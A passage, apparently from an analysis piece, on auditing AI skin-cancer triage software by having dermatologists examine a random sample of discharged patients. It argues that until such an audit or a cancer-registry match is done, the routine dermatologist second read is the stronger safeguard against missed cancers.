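A hospital could solve this by having a dermatologist examine a random sample of cleared patients in person. If one in 200 has cancer, examining 1,000 of them would find about five cancers and put the true rate between about 0.2% and 1.2%. At Thomas's two sites, 1,000 patients would have been nearly half of those the software discharged. Across 18 trusts, they would be a small fraction, and the dermatologists would know they were looking for the system's mistakes. Until someone has done this or matched the discharged patients to the cancer registry, the dermatologists' association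 has a stronger case than NICE, because the second read is the only routine check that finds missed cancers before the patient comes back.
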